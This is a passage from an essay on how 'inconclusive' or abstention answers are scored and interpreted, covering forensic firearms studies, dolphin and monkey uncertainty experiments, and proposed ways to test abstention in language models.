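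Three later sources allow the same calculations. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) gave 173 examiners deliberately difficult bullets and cartridge cases to compare. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) tested 228 examiners on cartridge cases from guns that had been in general circulation. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) analyse a 2023 commercial proficiency test in which none of the questioned bullets came from the known gun.

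The table covers only comparisons between different guns, so every identification is a false positive. The last three columns show the false-positive rate recomputed under each of the three ways of scoring an abstention. The proficiency-test row leaves out one bullet that was very easy to eliminate.

| Study | Identified / inconclusive / eliminated | Inconclusive counted as correct | Dropped | Counted as an error |
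|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and colleagues, cartridge cases | 22 / 735 / 1,421 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 34.8% |
| Monson and colleagues, cartridge cases | 26 / 1,434 / 1,375 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% |
| Monson and colleagues, bullets | 20 / 1,861 / 961 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66.2% |
| Guyll and colleagues, cartridge cases | 5 / 323 / 572 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 36.4% |
| 2023 proficiency test, bullets | 161 / 407 / 272 | 19.2% | 37.2% | 67.6% |

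Dropping the inconclusive results at most roughly triples the rate of false identifications. Counting them as errors can multiply the rate by more than 90, but it then no longer measures false identifications, because most of the counted errors are inconclusive results.

### Can "inconclusive" be a mistake?

Dror and Scurich (2020) argue in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science* that an inconclusive decision can be right or wrong, depending on the evidence. An examiner makes a mistake by reporting "inconclusive" when the marks are clear enough to settle the matter, or by reporting an identification when they aren't. On this view, a study that never counts "inconclusive" as wrong leaves out some errors.

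Monson and colleagues reply that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so the true answer can't contradict the examiner. They also regard the inconclusive option as a safeguard against bad identifications. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (2019) uses formal decision analysis to argue that an inconclusive decision can be defined as precisely as the other two verdicts.

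The decision-theoretic defence also partly supports Dror and Scurich. If "inconclusive" is the best choice when the chance of error is high enough, it is a poor choice when that chance is very low. An examiner can therefore be wrong to abstain even though "inconclusive" is never false. Whether abstaining was wrong depends on how strong the evidence was and how bad each outcome would be, which we can't learn from the true source of the bullet.

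One proposal is to let a panel of experts decide whether the evidence was sufficient. Monson and colleagues describe several problems with this. In one study, 13 firearms examiners agreed unanimously on only 7 of 20 comparisons. In a study of palm prints, 45 identifications conflicted with a consensus that the prints came from different people. The consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases, so a panel could mark a correct answer as an error.

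*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* notes that writers have proposed nearly every possible way to treat inconclusive decisions, including ignoring them and counting them as neither correct nor incorrect. The choice doesn't affect the chance that a reported identification is false, which a court may need to know. In Baldwin and colleagues' study, 22 of 1,097 identifications (2%) were false. That percentage does depend on the mix of items, which included twice as many different-gun comparisons as same-gun ones.

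The inconclusive results still matter for judging whether the 2% would hold in casework. The examiners knew they were in a study. If they abstained on difficult comparisons that they would have answered in a real case, the study would understate the risk of a false identification. Counting all the abstentions as errors wouldn't correct for this, because nobody knows which would have become identifications.

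### What the inconclusive results reveal

Some examiners in Baldwin and colleagues' study abstained far more than others. On the ten comparisons between different guns, 96 examiners never answered "inconclusive" and 45 always did. Those 45 gave 450 of the 735 inconclusive answers, or 61%. Some participants said they could not eliminate a gun in a test that used only one model of gun and one type of ammunition. In Monson and colleagues' study, 7% of examiners worked under a laboratory policy against eliminating a gun because of differences in its individual marks. For these examiners, "inconclusive" may have meant "not an identification" even when the marks differed clearly.

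This would help explain why an inconclusive verdict carries information about whether the same gun was used. Guyll and colleagues found inconclusive rates of 35.9% for different guns and 6.5% for the same gun. They measure the information with a likelihood ratio, which compares how often a verdict occurs in each case. For HiPoint pistols, an inconclusive result multiplied the odds that the guns were different by about 56. For Berettas, which leave fewer usable marks, it multiplied them by about 3. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the guns were different would be 98% after an inconclusive result for a HiPoint and 76% for a Beretta. Guyll and colleagues therefore want prosecutors to disclose inconclusive results to the defence.

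The figures from the other studies vary as much. In Baldwin and colleagues' study, the inconclusive rate for different guns was about 33 times the rate for the same gun. In Monson and colleagues' study, it was about 3 times as high for bullets and 2 times as high for cartridge cases. Interpreting "inconclusive" requires knowing the type of gun, the difficulty of the comparison and the examiner's habits. Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, also found more inconclusive results for different sources than for the same source in some regions. They proposed a common way to calculate error rates that would reduce the effect of this imbalance.

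Many American firearms examiners divide "inconclusive" into three grades. A means some agreement between the individual marks, B means neither agreement nor disagreement, and C means some disagreement. In Monson and colleagues' bullet comparisons, examiners used A at almost the same rate for bullets from the same gun (9.0%) and from different guns (9.4%), so an A gave almost no information about the source. They used C about ten times as often for different-gun pairs (26.2%) as for same-gun pairs (2.6%). Combining the grades hides that many inconclusive results were cautious eliminations.

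*How to make better forensic decisions* uses signal detection theory to criticise the third option for giving the same label to everything between an examiner's thresholds for identification and elimination. Scurich and Albright recommend collecting confidence ratings for every judgment instead, which would separate each examiner's sensitivity from their criterion.

An account of the 2023 proficiency test describes one examiner who had planned to answer "inconclusive" but mistakenly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed it. Forced by this mistake to give a definite verdict, the examiner chose the nearest one and made a false identification. Other participants assumed that at least one bullet had to match, so misunderstandings about the third option explain only some of the errors.

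That test also shows why an evaluator needs to control the items. A laboratory bought two copies and found that only one had marks clear enough for definite conclusions, although the same guns had produced both. An inconclusive answer could have been overcautious on that copy and reasonable on the other. The test's provider accepted both "elimination" and "inconclusive" as correct, so the official score couldn't distinguish an examiner who reached a conclusion from one who abstained.

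### The "uncertain" response in animals

Animals can't explain what they mean by a third response, so researchers have to infer it from when the animals use it. *The Uncertain Response in the Bottlenosed Dolphin* (J. David Smith and colleagues, 1995) describes a dolphin trained to press one paddle when it heard a 2,100-hertz tone and another when it heard a lower tone. A third paddle let it decline the trial and move on to an easier one. The dolphin used the third paddle most for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which it had the most trouble telling apart from the 2,100-hertz tone. People given a similar task produced a similar pattern.

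Smith and colleagues later found the same pattern in rhesus monkeys that judged whether a box on a screen was densely or sparsely filled with dots. The researchers took this as evidence that the monkeys could monitor their own uncertainty.

Critics proposed a simpler explanation. Tones near the boundary had often led to errors and missed rewards, so the dolphin could have learned to press the third paddle for those tones. It would then be sorting sounds into low, middle and high without assessing its chance of being right. In classifier terms, the "uncertain" response would be a neutral class. Knowing which tones prompt the response can't show which explanation is right, because the middle tones are also the difficult ones.

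One way to separate the explanations is to make it hard for the animal to learn which items lead to errors. In a 2006 experiment, Smith and colleagues had two monkeys complete blocks of trials before receiving any feedback. The rewards and penalties were then grouped together rather than given in trial order, so the monkeys couldn't easily connect a penalty with a particular picture. One monkey still declined the trials that were difficult for it, as human participants did, but the other did not. The experiment therefore shows that a monkey can still decline difficult trials when feedback is delayed, but it is weak evidence about monkeys in general.

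The dispute continued after the experiment. In 2012, Mike Le Pelley argued that a simple reinforcement-learning model that cannot monitor its own uncertainty could reproduce the pattern monkeys showed under delayed feedback. Even scrambled feedback contains some information, because blocks with more difficult trials bring fewer rewards on average.

A second approach compares "uncertain" directly with "middle". In 2009, Michael Beran, Smith and colleagues gave six capuchin monkeys two versions of the density task. In one, a third response earned a reward if the picture was of middling density. In the other, the third response let the monkey decline the trial. Both versions used the same pictures, so a monkey that treated "uncertain" as a middle category should have used the two responses similarly. The capuchins readily used "middle" but hardly used "uncertain". When the researchers made the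 pace and rewards of the two tasks more alike, five of the six monkeys behaved as before, and one began to use "uncertain" appropriately.

This shows that an animal can use one of the two responses without the other, but it doesn't show that capuchins lack any sense of uncertainty. With two choices, a monkey that guesses still gets a reward half the time, so declining may not be worthwhile. When Beran and colleagues raised the number of choices to six in a later study, capuchins became more willing to decline, as Chow's rule predicts.

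The third approach adds a second task. In 2013, Smith and colleagues had rhesus monkeys classify pictures by density while holding something in memory. This reduced "uncertain" responses much more than "middle" responses. If both had come from the same learned rule about middling pictures, the memory task should have affected them similarly. The difference suggests that declining a trial draws on limited mental resources that sorting a picture into a middle category doesn't need. It doesn't show that the monkeys consciously felt unsure, and a critic could still argue that declining is a harder habit to maintain than choosing "middle".

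### Which of these designs researchers have used on models

Split-ballot designs have carried over to models most directly, as in Ling and colleagues' tests of "Unknown" and Marcuzzi and colleagues' tests of "Prefer not to answer". Unlike a survey participant, a model can answer both versions of a question in separate conversations, with no memory of the first, so an evaluator can compare the answers item by item.

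Researchers have also given models forced-choice follow-ups and asked them why they abstained, but the models' reasons have been less useful than people's explanations of their midpoint answers. The unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench* resemble the survey question about the obscure trade act.

Scurich and Albright recommend that firearms examiners give a confidence rating on every item, which is already common in model research. Kumaran and colleagues went further by changing a model's internal confidence and observing how often it abstained. This is stronger evidence that confidence influences abstention than a correlation would be. But they didn't test whether the same change would affect the use of a "middle" label.

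No one seems to have run that comparison on language models. A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same graded items, such as reviews that range from hostile to enthusiastic. One copy would earn a reward for labelling middling reviews "mixed", and the other would earn a smaller, fixed reward whenever it declined to label a review. The researcher could then give both copies a second task and see whether it reduced declining more than it reduced "mixed" labels. A difference would suggest that the two responses depend on different processes. No difference would be harder to interpret, because a second task may not strain a language model the way a memory task strains a monkey.

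Another gap is the lack of delayed feedback. A model receives no feedback during an ordinary test, but its earlier training may have taught it which kinds of question bring penalties. Methods such as TruthRL reward each response separately, so a model could learn to say "I don't know" to questions about obscure people without estimating its chance of being right. Training on the total score for a mixed batch of questions would make that link harder to learn. Testing the model afterwards on unfamiliar subjects, some easy for it and some difficult, would show whether it abstains on questions it tends to get wrong or on subjects that training had penalised.
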